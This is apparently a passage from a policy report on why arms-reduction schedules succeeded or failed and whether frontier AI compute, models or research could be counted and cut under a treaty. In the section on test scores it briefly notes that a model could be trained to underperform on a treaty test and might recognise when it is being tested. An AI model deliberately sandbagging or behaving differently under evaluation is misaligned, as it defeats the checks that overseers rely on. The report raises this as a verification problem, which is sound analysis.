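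The completed schedule covered only the weapons that states had declared. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with a nerve agent from the Soviet-designed Novichok family. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. The amount used was too small to affect the military balance, but the attack revived the American argument of 1961 that watching a state destroy its declared weapons does not show what other weapons it has.

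### Syria's compressed timetable

In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. The United States blamed the Syrian government and threatened air strikes. In September it agreed with Russia on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons within about nine months. The convention's Executive Council and the UN Security Council adopted the plan on 27 September, and Syria joined the convention in October.

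| Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy equipment for making and filling weapons | 1 November 2013 | On time |
| Ship out the most dangerous chemicals | 31 December 2013 | First load left on 7 January 2014 |
| Ship out the other chemicals | 5 February 2014 | Last load left on 23 June 2014 |
| Finish destruction | 30 June 2014 | Most by late 2014, the last in January 2016 |

Syria had declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. Under the ordinary schedule, it could have kept 99 per cent of its Category 1 weapons for almost five years. The emergency plan also changed the order of destruction by requiring Syria to destroy its production equipment first, so that it could not easily replace the weapons it was about to lose. The chemicals then left the country, which required special permission from the Security Council because the convention normally forbids transferring chemical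 weapons to anyone. An American ship, the *Cape Ray*, neutralised about 600 tonnes at sea in 42 days.

Syria's cuts did not have to be balanced against a rival's, because no rival was disarming in return. Its stock was also small and mostly bulk chemicals, which are easier to destroy than filled shells. Russia and the United States could not have shipped tens of thousands of tonnes abroad, so their lateness should not be measured against Syria's speed. Syria's schedule depended on the threat of force and joint pressure from Washington and Moscow, and it still slipped by several months.

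The more serious failure was in the baseline, Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons, in which inspectors kept finding gaps. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, and investigators for the United Nations and the convention's organisation held the Syrian government responsible. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021. After the government fell in December 2024, its successors let inspectors return to look for what it had never declared.

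## What made the schedules work or fail

States have carried out four detailed reduction schedules more or less in full: those of the INF Treaty, the CFE Treaty, START I and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The table compares them with the two plans of 1962 and the two SALT agreements.

| Plan or treaty | Unit counted | Baseline | Rule for the cuts | Stages | Next stage begins | What inspectors check | Outcome |
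|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet draft, 1962 | Delivery vehicles, soldiers | Declarations | Vehicles to zero, equal troop ceilings | Three in 4 years | When the disarmament organisation agrees | Mainly destruction | No treaty |
| US outline, 1962 | Weapons of each model | Declarations | Same percentage for all | Three, the first two of 3 years each | After a review, with disputes going to the Security Council | Destruction, and zones the rival picks | No treaty |
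| SALT I, 1972 | Launchers | Mostly American counts | Freeze | None | – | Nothing on site | Both sides kept to it, but added warheads |
| SALT II, 1979 | Delivery vehicles | Declarations | Equal ceiling | Two, ending in 1981 | On a date | Nothing on site | Never in force, no cuts |
| INF, 1987 | Warheads, then missiles | Declarations, inspected | Equal ceiling, then zero | 29 months and 7 months | On a date | Bases, destruction, one factory on each side | Finished on time in 1991; ban ended in 2019 |
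| CFE, 1990 | Tanks and four other types | Declarations, inspected | Same share of each state's excess | 16, 12 and 12 months | On a date | Bases and destruction | Nearly finished on time in 1995; Russia suspended it in 2007 |
| START I, 1991 | Delivery vehicles, warheads by counting rule | Declarations, inspected | Equal ceilings | 36, 24 and 24 months | On a date | Bases and destruction | Finished on time in 2001 |
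| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Tonnes of agent | Declarations, inspected | Same percentage for all, to zero | Deadlines in years 3, 5, 7 and 10 | On a date | Depots and destruction | Finished in 2023, 11 years after the last permitted date |

### Dates instead of joint decisions

In 1961 the two governments agreed that a new stage would begin only after a review and a decision that states had finished the last one. The treaties behind the four completed schedules instead set every deadline from the day of entry into force, and no clause makes a phase wait for a council or the other side to approve the previous one. The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closest to the 1961 plan, because its members vote on extensions, but an extension moves only the deadline of the state that asked for it.

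Under these four treaties, inspectors were at work throughout, and a government that disliked their findings could stop cutting or withdraw. This limited the advantage that fixed dates would otherwise give cheats, which Western negotiators had complained about in 1955. Fixed dates differ from joint decisions mostly in who has to act. To halt the process, a government that could have stalled a joint decision by asking more questions must openly break the schedule or leave the treaty.

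Governments still set conditions, but these had to be met before the first phase. START I had to wait until Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and other conditions kept START II and the adapted CFE Treaty from ever taking effect. An unmet condition can stop an agreement this way, but at least it does so before anyone has disarmed.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because no schedule with a joint decision between its stages ever started, and one might have worked if it had.

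### Why small steps help

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagines two parties who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second has a reason to keep the money, and since both can see this, neither pays. If they split the gift into many small payments, neither risks more than one payment at a time, and a party that cheats loses all of the other's later payments.

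For disarmament, the argument comes down to a simple condition. A side complies if

gain from cheating now < chance of detection × value of what cooperation still offers.

Suppose that cheating on one large cut would gain a state 100, that the other side would detect it with a probability of 0.8, and that the state would then lose cooperation worth 60. Its expected loss is 0.8 × 60 = 48, which is less than the gain, so it cheats. If the two sides divide the cut into ten equal parts, cheating on the first gains only 10, while the expected loss is still about 43 (0.8 × 54), because nine-tenths of the benefit of cooperation is yet to come.

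Small steps also give inspectors more chances to catch cheating. Even if they have only a 20 per cent chance of catching a violation at each of ten steps, a state that cheats at every step has an 89 per cent chance of being caught at least once.

But hidden weapons are worth more as the rival's force shrinks, so ten equal steps can carry very unequal temptations.

Schelling also points out that small steps can help the violator. If the only available punishment is drastic, a state can break the rules a little at a time without provoking it. He suggests small penalties for small offences, such as a modest cut in foreign aid each time a little of it is misused. The treaties phased the reductions, but their main remedy for serious cheating was withdrawal. NATO members imposed a smaller penalty in 2011, when they stopped giving Russia their CFE data, but by then Russia had been withholding its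 own for almost four years.

### The last step

A side that cheats at the last step has no future cooperation to lose. In the example, each of the ten steps is worth 6. At the seventh step, three more lie ahead, worth 18 in total, and 0.8 × 18 = 14.4, which is more than the gain of 10 from cheating. At the eighth, only two lie ahead, worth 12, and 0.8 × 12 = 9.6, which is less than the gain.

Both sides can predict that the eighth step will fail. Cheating at the seventh would therefore forfeit no later reductions, so each side gains by cheating there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to the first, so in theory the schedule collapses before it starts.

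A lasting benefit beyond the last step prevents this. If a state that finishes honestly keeps something worth more than 12.5, it stands to lose more than 10 by cheating even at the tenth step, and every earlier step is also safe. A stake of about a fifth of the bargain's total value is therefore enough to sustain the whole bargain.

In the schedules that were completed, countries had reasons to keep cooperating after the last cuts. When Soviet crews destroyed the last SS-20s in May 1991, Moscow was about to sign START I and wanted Western loans. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can buy some chemicals that other members may not sell to outsiders. Ukraine had much less protection after its last step. It sent its last warheads to Russia in 1996, relying on security assurances from 1994, and Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Ukraine had never had operational control of the warheads, so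 keeping them might not have deterred Russia. Still, by 2014 Russia had nothing more to gain from the bargain and could keep what it had already received.

Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, worked out how large each step should be when no step can be reversed. They mention disarmament as an example, because complex weapons are hard to rebuild. In their model, a state can punish a rival only by refusing to disarm further, so some weapons must always be left to remove. The steps therefore shrink but never end. If a unit of disarmament lowers the payoff of the side that makes it by 0.6 a year and raises the other side's by 1, and both value next year's results at 90 per cent of this year's, the best schedule removes a third of the remaining weapons each year. That eliminates 56 per cent of the weapons after two years and 87 per cent after five. If both sides valued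 next year's results at 60 per cent or less, they would never disarm at all.

In that example, losses and benefits stay constant from unit to unit. If they change smoothly instead, the two sides stop short of the best outcome. Near the end, one more joint step brings each side almost no net benefit, while a side that holds back still avoids the full loss from its own step.

Only the INF schedule resembles this pattern, with a large first phase and a small second one. START I, the CFE Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention all ended with their largest cuts. The model explains why there were steps better than it explains how large they were. It assumes that each side can see all of the other's actions, and it leaves out the time needed to build a destruction plant. The parties' nuclear arsenals also made cheating on the last step less rewarding than it is in the examples above.

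The point at which further cuts to a nuclear arsenal become dangerous depends on what the weapons are for. Feiveson, Ullman and von Hippel (1985) recall that the US Navy once argued that 232 Polaris missiles able to survive an attack would be enough to destroy the Soviet Union. The Strategic Air Command was then listing 645 Soviet airfields as targets. A government that wants only to retaliate against cities can cut to a few hundred missiles before the next step frightens it, while one that wants to hit every airfield would be frightened much sooner.

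Lockwood and Thomas also found that a little reversibility helps. It makes cheating more profitable but also makes punishment harsher, and the second effect is larger when the amount of reversibility is small. Diplomats have preferred irreversibility. The Non-Proliferation Treaty conferences of 2000 and 2010 both endorsed it as a principle, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament*. Their preference is reasonable because the model leaves out secret rearmament, which is easier if states keep the parts. START I combined the two approaches. It required states to destroy launchers but let them store a limited number of warheads that they could put back.

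### Inspection that reveals too much

This report has so far treated the chance of detection as fixed, but that chance depends on how much governments decide to let inspectors see. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this decision is the main obstacle to arms control, because inspectors who see enough to prove that a state is complying may also see how to attack it.

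Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Leaving out a small discount for time, the first state complies if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret programme succeeds within one period, and *τ* is the chance that the other side detects it if it has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value the agreement creates. *G* is how much better off the state would be with the new weapons than if it were caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of the programme. A successful programme counts as discovered because a state gains bargaining power from new weapons only by revealing them.

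Suppose *S* is 60, *G* is 300 and *k* is 5. If a programme has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, inspectors need to detect it about 35 per cent of the time. If the chance is 20 per cent, they need to detect it about 90 per cent of the time. Inspection therefore has to be much more intrusive when breakout is faster.

Openness also has an upper limit. If a state reveals too much, the state watching it would do better to use what it has learned to attack, or to build weapons aimed at the weak points. An agreement is possible only if a state can prove compliance without revealing that much. The problem does not arise if satellites and spies can verify compliance by themselves.

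Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Spies could see a battleship during the years it took to build, while limits on aircraft would have required inspectors in civilian factories. Britain refused such inspectors partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had, and so how little its promise to defend France was worth. In Iraq after 1991, inspectors wanted access to the office that both hid weapons programmes and guarded Saddam Hussein. He obstructed them even after suspending those programmes, and Washington took this as proof that he still had weapons.

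The theory fits most of the arms control cases. In 1961 Valerian Zorin made almost exactly this argument against counting the weapons a state still had. SALT I and SALT II limited things that satellites could count. Tanks and chemical depots are not near many other secrets. The INF Treaty opened only one missile factory on each side. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States had first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept them itself.

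The theory also helps explain the end of inspections under New START. When Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, he complained that the West had helped Ukraine strike Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect them. An inspector's report on a bomber base is clearly more dangerous while the base is under attack, though Putin had other reasons too.

Two of Coe and Vaynman's tests are less convincing. They say that the 1964 freeze proposal failed and SALT I succeeded because satellites improved in the meantime. But the Soviet Union was also far behind in launchers in 1964 and ahead by 1972, which would have been reason enough to refuse the first offer and accept the second. In the INF case, they credit better inspection methods and a change of mind in Moscow, where political leaders decided that the military was mostly hiding waste and incompetence. But Soviet factories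 held much the same secrets in 1987 as in 1983, and if a new leader can turn a severe trade-off into a mild one by thinking about it differently, the trade-off is partly political.

Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspection revealed nothing beyond compliance, a deal would always be possible, no matter how fast the other side could arm. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would notice cheating at once and respond just as it would have without a deal. This works for a freeze, but a state that has destroyed half of its missiles can no longer respond that way. Even with perfect inspection, deep cuts therefore require small steps or a reserve large enough to cover the time it takes to rebuild.

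### Letting the rival choose

None of this solves the problem of 1962, when neither side could say how many tanks a missile was worth. Stephen Salter, an engineering professor at the University of Edinburgh, proposed a way around it in the 1980s, using the rule by which one child cuts a cake and the other picks a piece. Spencer (1985), in *New Proposal Would Cut Through Arms Asymmetries*, describes the procedure:

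1. Each side lists all its nuclear weapons and gives each one a percentage of the total military value, adding up to 100.
2. Each side picks weapons worth, say, 1 per cent from the other's list, and the owner destroys them.
3. Both sides revalue what they have left and start again.

Suppose that A has 1,000 land-based missiles, which it says make up 40 per cent of its force's value, and 500 submarine missiles, which make up the other 60 per cent. B may choose which 1 per cent of that value A gives up, either 25 land-based missiles or about 8 submarine missiles. B thinks the land-based missiles make up 80 per cent of the threat because they are better suited to a surprise attack. It chooses 25 of them, which reduces the threat by 2 per cent in its view, while A loses only 1 per cent of what it values. If B's list works the same way, each side thinks the threat it faces has fallen by a larger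 percentage than the value of its own force. Disagreement about the value of weapons would therefore make the bargain more attractive.

Salter also allowed new weapons. A side that added a missile would have to give it a value, and the rival could then remove weapons of equal value from anywhere on the list, including the new missile.

A can exploit the scheme when it can guess what B will pick. If A declares its land-based missiles to be worth 70 per cent instead of 40, B still prefers them but can remove only 14, so A loses less than 0.6 per cent of its real strength. This is risky for A because it has undervalued its submarine missiles, and B could remove 17 of those instead of 8. Two governments that know each other's fears would probably both exaggerate, and the cuts would shrink.

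Like any percentage cut, the scheme also keeps the ratio between the two sides roughly the same. It requires each government to tell its rival which weapons it relies on most, which is information Coe and Vaynman expect states to protect. It does not address weapons missing from the list. Every dispute over a baseline from 1955 to Syria suggests that verification is harder than the fairly easy task Spencer describes.

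Peter Lewis tried to extend the idea to many countries. If there were 100, each would sort its forces into 10,000 packages, and each of the other 99 would remove one, for a total cut of about 1 per cent. They would choose in a rotating order, so that no two picked the same package. Each country would also set aside a minimum force that the others could not cut. Lewis thought the disputes would then take place within each government, where a president could settle them. But he did not say how to set the minimum forces, and doing so would be hard. Allies could also waste their turns by picking each other's least useful weapons.

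According to Spencer, nobody had organised negotiations this way by 1985. The later treaties instead used common units and bargained over the exchange rates, which they could do because they left a lot out. Chalmers (1991), in *Reciprocal Disarmament*, notes that no treaty can measure everything that matters to military strength. A limited treaty does not have to, provided both sides accept what it leaves uncounted.

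### Whether the end of the Cold War explains the success

Governments signed all four completed schedules between December 1987 and January 1993, which makes it harder to credit the schedules' design for their success. Perhaps the Soviet Union had stopped competing by then, and almost any timetable would have worked.

Some evidence suggests that reductions depended more on political relations than on negotiated schedules. Gorbachev announced large troop cuts before the CFE talks began, and the United States later went far below its CFE limits. *Superpower Nuclear Minimalism*, a Los Alamos paper written soon after the Cold War, describes the two countries as apparently competing to get rid of weapons, with unilateral cuts replacing long negotiations. When relations worsened, governments abandoned the INF and CFE treaties, which had made the rivalry more predictable, according to the American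 Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), citing Colin Gray's *House of Cards* (1992), ridicules the idea that hostile governments will limit the forces they most need, and says that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the process. The claim about violations has some support, since NATO kept to most of the CFE Treaty for years after Russia stopped. The claim about hostile governments is too strong. SALT I limited Soviet launchers at the height of a Soviet build-up. The INF Treaty, signed almost two years before the Berlin Wall fell, required the Soviet Union to destroy a missile that its officers considered among their best. Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2017, three years after it seized Crimea. Russia and the United States also both met New START's limits on time in February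 2018, though most of those cuts were American.

In the autumn of 1991 Bush and Gorbachev each announced that he would withdraw or destroy most of his country's short-range nuclear weapons. They had no treaty, schedule, agreed baseline or inspections. Both sides removed thousands of weapons, so the political change was enough to produce large cuts. But nobody could confirm what Russia had kept, whereas START I's inspectors could check the weapons that remained under that treaty.

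Politics probably decides whether governments want an agreement, and the schedule affects how far they can safely carry it out. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* similarly argues that both sides must be seriously open to a deal before it is useful to discuss enforcement. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) sees little such openness now and an aversion even to balanced restraint, partly because nuclear powers fear that their rivals want to remove or control their governments.

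However, adversaries may be able to reach an agreement while they are still rivals. Jane Vaynman argues in a 2026 book, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, that uncertainty caused by a new leader or domestic unrest can itself lead adversaries to agree. Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 fits this argument.

### Conditions that the cases support

The best-supported condition for success is a baseline that both sides can check, in units that are hard to hide. NATO and the Warsaw Pact reached agreement only after they switched from counting soldiers to counting tanks. Politics had also changed, so the switch alone may not explain the agreement. But in Syria, even joint pressure from the United States and Russia could not make up for a false declaration.

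Rivals also need a rule that gives the weaker side a reason to join. Equal ceilings did this in the INF, CFE and START treaties. The side that was ahead usually got something in return, such as the removal of the Pershing II or a generous counting rule for bombers. The Chemical Weapons Convention did without equal ceilings, probably because few of its members relied on chemical weapons to deter each other.

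The case for fixed dates and early inspection is reasonable but rests on only four treaties. The idea that states need something of value after the last cut has strong support in theory but less in the historical record, where its effect is hard to separate from that of good relations.

Throughout every completed schedule, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, kept enough nuclear weapons to survive if the other side cheated. This limits how far the other conditions apply, because no pair of rivals has yet used a schedule to give up the weapons on which both thought their survival depended.

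## Whether frontier AI capability can be counted and reduced in units

Under the reduction schedules that states completed, inspectors counted missiles, launchers, tanks and tonnes of chemical agent. They could find these things, watch crews destroy them, and assume that whatever remained was about as dangerous as the year before.

A staged reduction in frontier AI would need a unit with similar properties. The main candidates are AI chips, the electricity that data centres use, the operations used to train a model, the trained models, their test scores, and the researchers who build them.

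| Candidate unit | Identifiable | Countable by an outsider | Permanently removable | Keeps its worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, in H100-equivalents | Yes | Roughly, at large sites | Yes, if production is limited too | No, better methods get more from each chip |
| Data-centre power | Yes | Fairly well | No, owners can reconnect it | No, newer chips need less |
| Training operations (FLOP) | Only from records | No | No | No, newer models need fewer |
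| Model weights | Yes, with access to the file | No | No, copies are easy to hide | For months rather than years |
| Test scores | Only for an agreed test | Only with access to the model | No | No, models outgrow the tests |
| Researchers | Loosely | Partly | No | Until AI can do their work |

### Chips and electricity

Analysts usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents, named after a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, they divide a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, so a chip twice as fast as the H100 counts as two.

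AI chips resemble missiles in that they are physical objects, a few factories make nearly all the best ones, and inspectors could watch them being crushed. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) adds that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence.

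Outsiders can estimate how much computing power a large site holds. In *Huawei Horinger*, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents. It based this estimate on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, company disclosures, and the supply and efficiency of Huawei's chips.

The H100-equivalent is an imperfect unit because it counts a chip's peak speed but not its memory or its links to other chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's compute grew 2.6 times in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6 times. Each H100-equivalent could therefore do almost 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. A state at its ceiling could get ahead, without raising its count, by replacing old chips with ones that have more memory or faster links.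 The American disarmament outline of 1962 had the same problem with modern missiles.

Chips can also be switched from one use to another. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving its users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. If a treaty had halved its chips, OpenAI could have shut down its services and kept its research at full size. This would have ruined the company, but a government that thought its survival depended on AI might order it. The government could also take over chips from other businesses, since a large part of the world's AI compute is not used by the leading developers, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

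Electricity is easier to observe than chips but a worse measure of capability. The Huawei site gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt. OpenAI, with 1.7 million H100-equivalents and 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, got about 900 per megawatt. An equal ceiling in megawatts would have left the American side with nearly twice the compute. Power is more useful as a check on other figures. If China declared 10,000 H100-equivalents at a site that was using 170 megawatts, inspectors would know something was wrong.

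### The American and Chinese shares

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned a smaller share, just over 5 per cent, at the end of 2025, while five American companies owned over 70 per cent. This estimate leaves out smuggled chips and the foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent compute.

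Smuggling alone makes the Chinese baseline very uncertain. Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were about a quarter of the world total, which implies about 20 million worldwide and a recorded Chinese stock of about 1 million. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in another 290,000 to 1.6 million by then, with a median of 660,000. That puts China's total at about 1.3 to 2.6 million, a range whose top is twice its bottom. By comparison, NATO and the Warsaw Pact never settled a dispute over troop numbers in which the higher figure was only 17 per cent above the lower one.

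The Federal Reserve (2026) likewise treats its figures for China as lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. China could resolve much of this uncertainty by declaring its chips and admitting inspectors, but it would have to reveal how many it had obtained despite American export controls.

American rules generally allow Chinese companies to use chips in other countries, according to Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling*. A treaty would have to specify whether such rented chips count against China's ceiling, the owner's or the host's, because inspectors cannot settle that question. The INF negotiators had a similar problem with the West German missiles that carried American warheads.

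### Training runs, weights and researchers

Some draft agreements limit the size of a training run, measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. The largest runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Outsiders cannot observe this number directly. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would reach 10²⁶ FLOP after 29 days, but it would look the same from a satellite before and after.

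FLOP counts are also an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it put more effort into the later stages of training on a smaller model. GPT-5 was clearly the better model, but a compute limit set between the two would have banned only GPT-4.5.

Trained models are hard to count because they are easy to copy. A model consists of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Barnett notes that the weights of the leading public models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers also save many copies during ordinary training. Nobody can prove that every copy is gone, even if the owner has deleted them all. Stevenson's 1961 objection to watching only the destruction of weapons applies even more strongly here, since a state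 could make extra copies before the inspectors arrived.

Giving up a model might matter only for a short time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in the first months of 2026, the best models with public weights were on average four months behind the best closed ones.

Researchers are harder to copy, but there is no agreed way to count them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that tens of thousands of people could help advance the frontier. The number is in the thousands if only technical staff at the leading companies count, and in the tens of millions if every software engineer does. A government can register these people or forbid them to work on AI, but they would still know how to do it.

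### Why test scores make poor units

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that arms control inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can check. Under the INF Treaty, for instance, inspectors could use a neutron detector to tell a banned SS-20 missile from a legal SS-25. They see no comparable method for predicting what harm an AI system might do. The nearest substitute is to test the system.

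A model's score can depend on its scaffold, the software that presents the tasks and handles the replies. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) draws on test results from outside sources, in which the scaffold generally differed between models even on the same test. If a treaty banned models scoring above 70 per cent, a model that scored 60 per cent with one scaffold and 95 per cent with another would be legal or illegal depending on which scaffold was used.

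A government would declare the lower score. It could also train a model to do badly on the treaty's test, and Scher notes that evaluators do not yet have reliable methods for testing a model that can tell it is being tested. START I guarded against a similar trick by using a missile's throw-weight to set a minimum warhead count, but nobody knows how to derive a minimum score from a model's size or training.

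Which model ranks higher also depends on the test. On Epoch AI's overall index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. Epoch AI's scores for software engineering put Fable ahead, 167 to 164. Each government would presumably prefer the test on which its rival's models do best.

Combining many tests solves only part of the problem. Ho and colleagues placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They assumed that

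score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *α* measures how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 100 per cent, and a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. They concede that no single number can really capture what a model can do.

The bigger obstacle to a percentage cut is that the scale has no natural zero. Adding the same amount to every *C* and *D* leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, so Ho and colleagues set one test's difficulty to zero. On that scale, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, and half of that is about 1.33, slightly below Claude 2.0, a model from 2023. If they had placed the zero one unit lower, GPT-5's capability would be 3.65, and half of that would correspond to 0.83 on the original scale, a far weaker model. A treaty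 therefore could not meaningfully require a 50 per cent cut in capability, though it could perhaps ban anything more capable than GPT-5.

### How quickly better methods undo a cut

Compute therefore comes closest to a workable unit, but its worth changes much faster than a missile's. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less of it. If these methods become *g* times as efficient each year, and a treaty cuts compute to 1/*k* of its former level, the old capability is within reach again after

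12 × ln *k* / ln *g* months.

Developers make up for a halving in about 7.6 months if the yearly gain is threefold, and in about 4.6 months if it is sixfold.

| Efficiency gain per year | Halving undone after | 90 per cent cut undone after | Compute that gives today's capability in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | 40 months | 12.5% |
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 25 months | 3.7% |
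| 6 times | 4.6 months | 15 months | 0.5% |
| 10 times | 3.6 months | 12 months | 0.1% |
| 60 times | 2.0 months | 6.7 months | 0.0005% |

START I's first deadline came after 36 months. If efficiency tripled every year, one chip at the end of that period could do as much as 27 can today. A ceiling on compute would then have to fall by two-thirds every year to hold capability at its present level, and faster to reduce capability.

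Nobody knows which row is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year. Three estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* imply that the compute needed for a given capability halves every six to eight months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 to 60 times a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviews estimates whose error bars run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. His own best guess is about ten, and he is 80 per cent confident that the true figure is between two and fifty.

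The estimates vary so much partly because companies often keep their training compute secret, and because models reach the top of most tests before anyone can measure a long trend. The choice of statistic also makes a large difference. MIRI's 16 and 60 come from the same data, but one is the median across capability levels and the other is a weighted average. An earlier paper by Ho assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one time, and a critic showed that dropping this assumption might make the growth rate up to nine times slower.

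The estimates do not all measure the same thing either. The usual figure, three times a year, covers 2012 to 2023 and only the first, largest stage of training. MIRI's figure covers 2023 to 2025, includes the later stages, and measures how little compute developers need to match a level of capability that someone has already reached. That is closer to the concern under a treaty, since a state that has cut its compute would want to regain a capability it used to have. But developers tune models to do well on popular tests, which probably inflates MIRI's figure. One commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought the estimate was too high, but that three times a year was too low.

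Efficiency might improve more slowly under a ceiling. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more as training runs get larger. They are the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In small experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

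On those figures, a thirtyfold cut in compute would also lose most of the transformer's advantage, so it would have the same effect as cutting the older design's compute by a factor of about 124. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to limit compute, but the experiments were tiny, and the estimate for large models extrapolates from them by five orders of magnitude. Ho also thinks much of the recent progress comes from better training data, which developers could keep improving with fewer chips.

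Distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a better one, can undo a cut even faster. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with about 3 per cent of its training compute. If efficiency triples each year, that saving would otherwise have taken more than three years. Distillation mainly reproduces capabilities that already exist, so it threatens a reduction more than a freeze. A treaty that cut training but left the old models in use would leave every developer with a model to distil from.

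Developers can also make up for less training by letting a model work longer on each problem. A limit on chips would restrict this, while a limit on training runs would not, but a state could still concentrate its remaining chips on the hardest problems if there were only a few.

### The objection from the National Institute for Public Policy

In July 2026 the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute sceptical of arms control, published a broader objection by Dodge and Hochberg (2026), *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They call it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. They compare AI to an industrial base, in which countries compete for chips, factories, talent and energy. The same model, they argue, can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, and an inspector would see no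 change in the inventory. They conclude that neither inspections nor ceilings can work for computing time, weights, engineers or power. According to a note at the end, the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, after a conversation with one of the two.

They are right about weights and engineers, and right that military use is hard to separate from civilian use. Coe and Vaynman's explanation of why the naval treaties left out aircraft supports this.

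Their case against counting chips is weaker. They want the United States to deny China advanced chips unilaterally, which requires knowing fairly well where the chips go. They say this works badly at present, with servers diverted through Singapore and Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Such leaks would also weaken a treaty, and would harm the United States more if it had cut its own compute in the meantime. But a treaty could let American inspectors enter Chinese data centres, which export controls do not.

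Barnett describes a plan that would count chips rather than AI in general. Governments would register existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and move every cluster above a certain size into data centres that inspectors can monitor. Owners could still run existing models there, but could not train more powerful ones. Chips might work only once their location had been verified. If the monitoring equipment proved untrustworthy, states could disconnect chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. Barnett cites the START talks as evidence that hostile states can accept intrusive inspections.

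This is a reasonable answer for the largest sites, but the register would have to be almost complete. Barnett says that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. If the register left out 1 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025, 200,000 would be unregistered, enough for at least two such training runs. The median estimate for smuggling into China is already three times that number. New chips would be much easier to register than those already sold.

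Barnett also acknowledges that governments may not admit inspectors to military data centres, that the monitoring technology is still at the prototype stage, and that developers are learning to spread one training run over many small sites. Above all, if efficiency keeps improving, a dangerous model might eventually need only a single consumer graphics card, and no register could cover all such cards. The same group therefore also wants to restrict research.

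### Verifying limits on research

Research can't be counted in units, so inspectors would have to look for signs of forbidden work. Scher describes 28 ways to do this, from whistleblowers and search warrants to automated code reviews.

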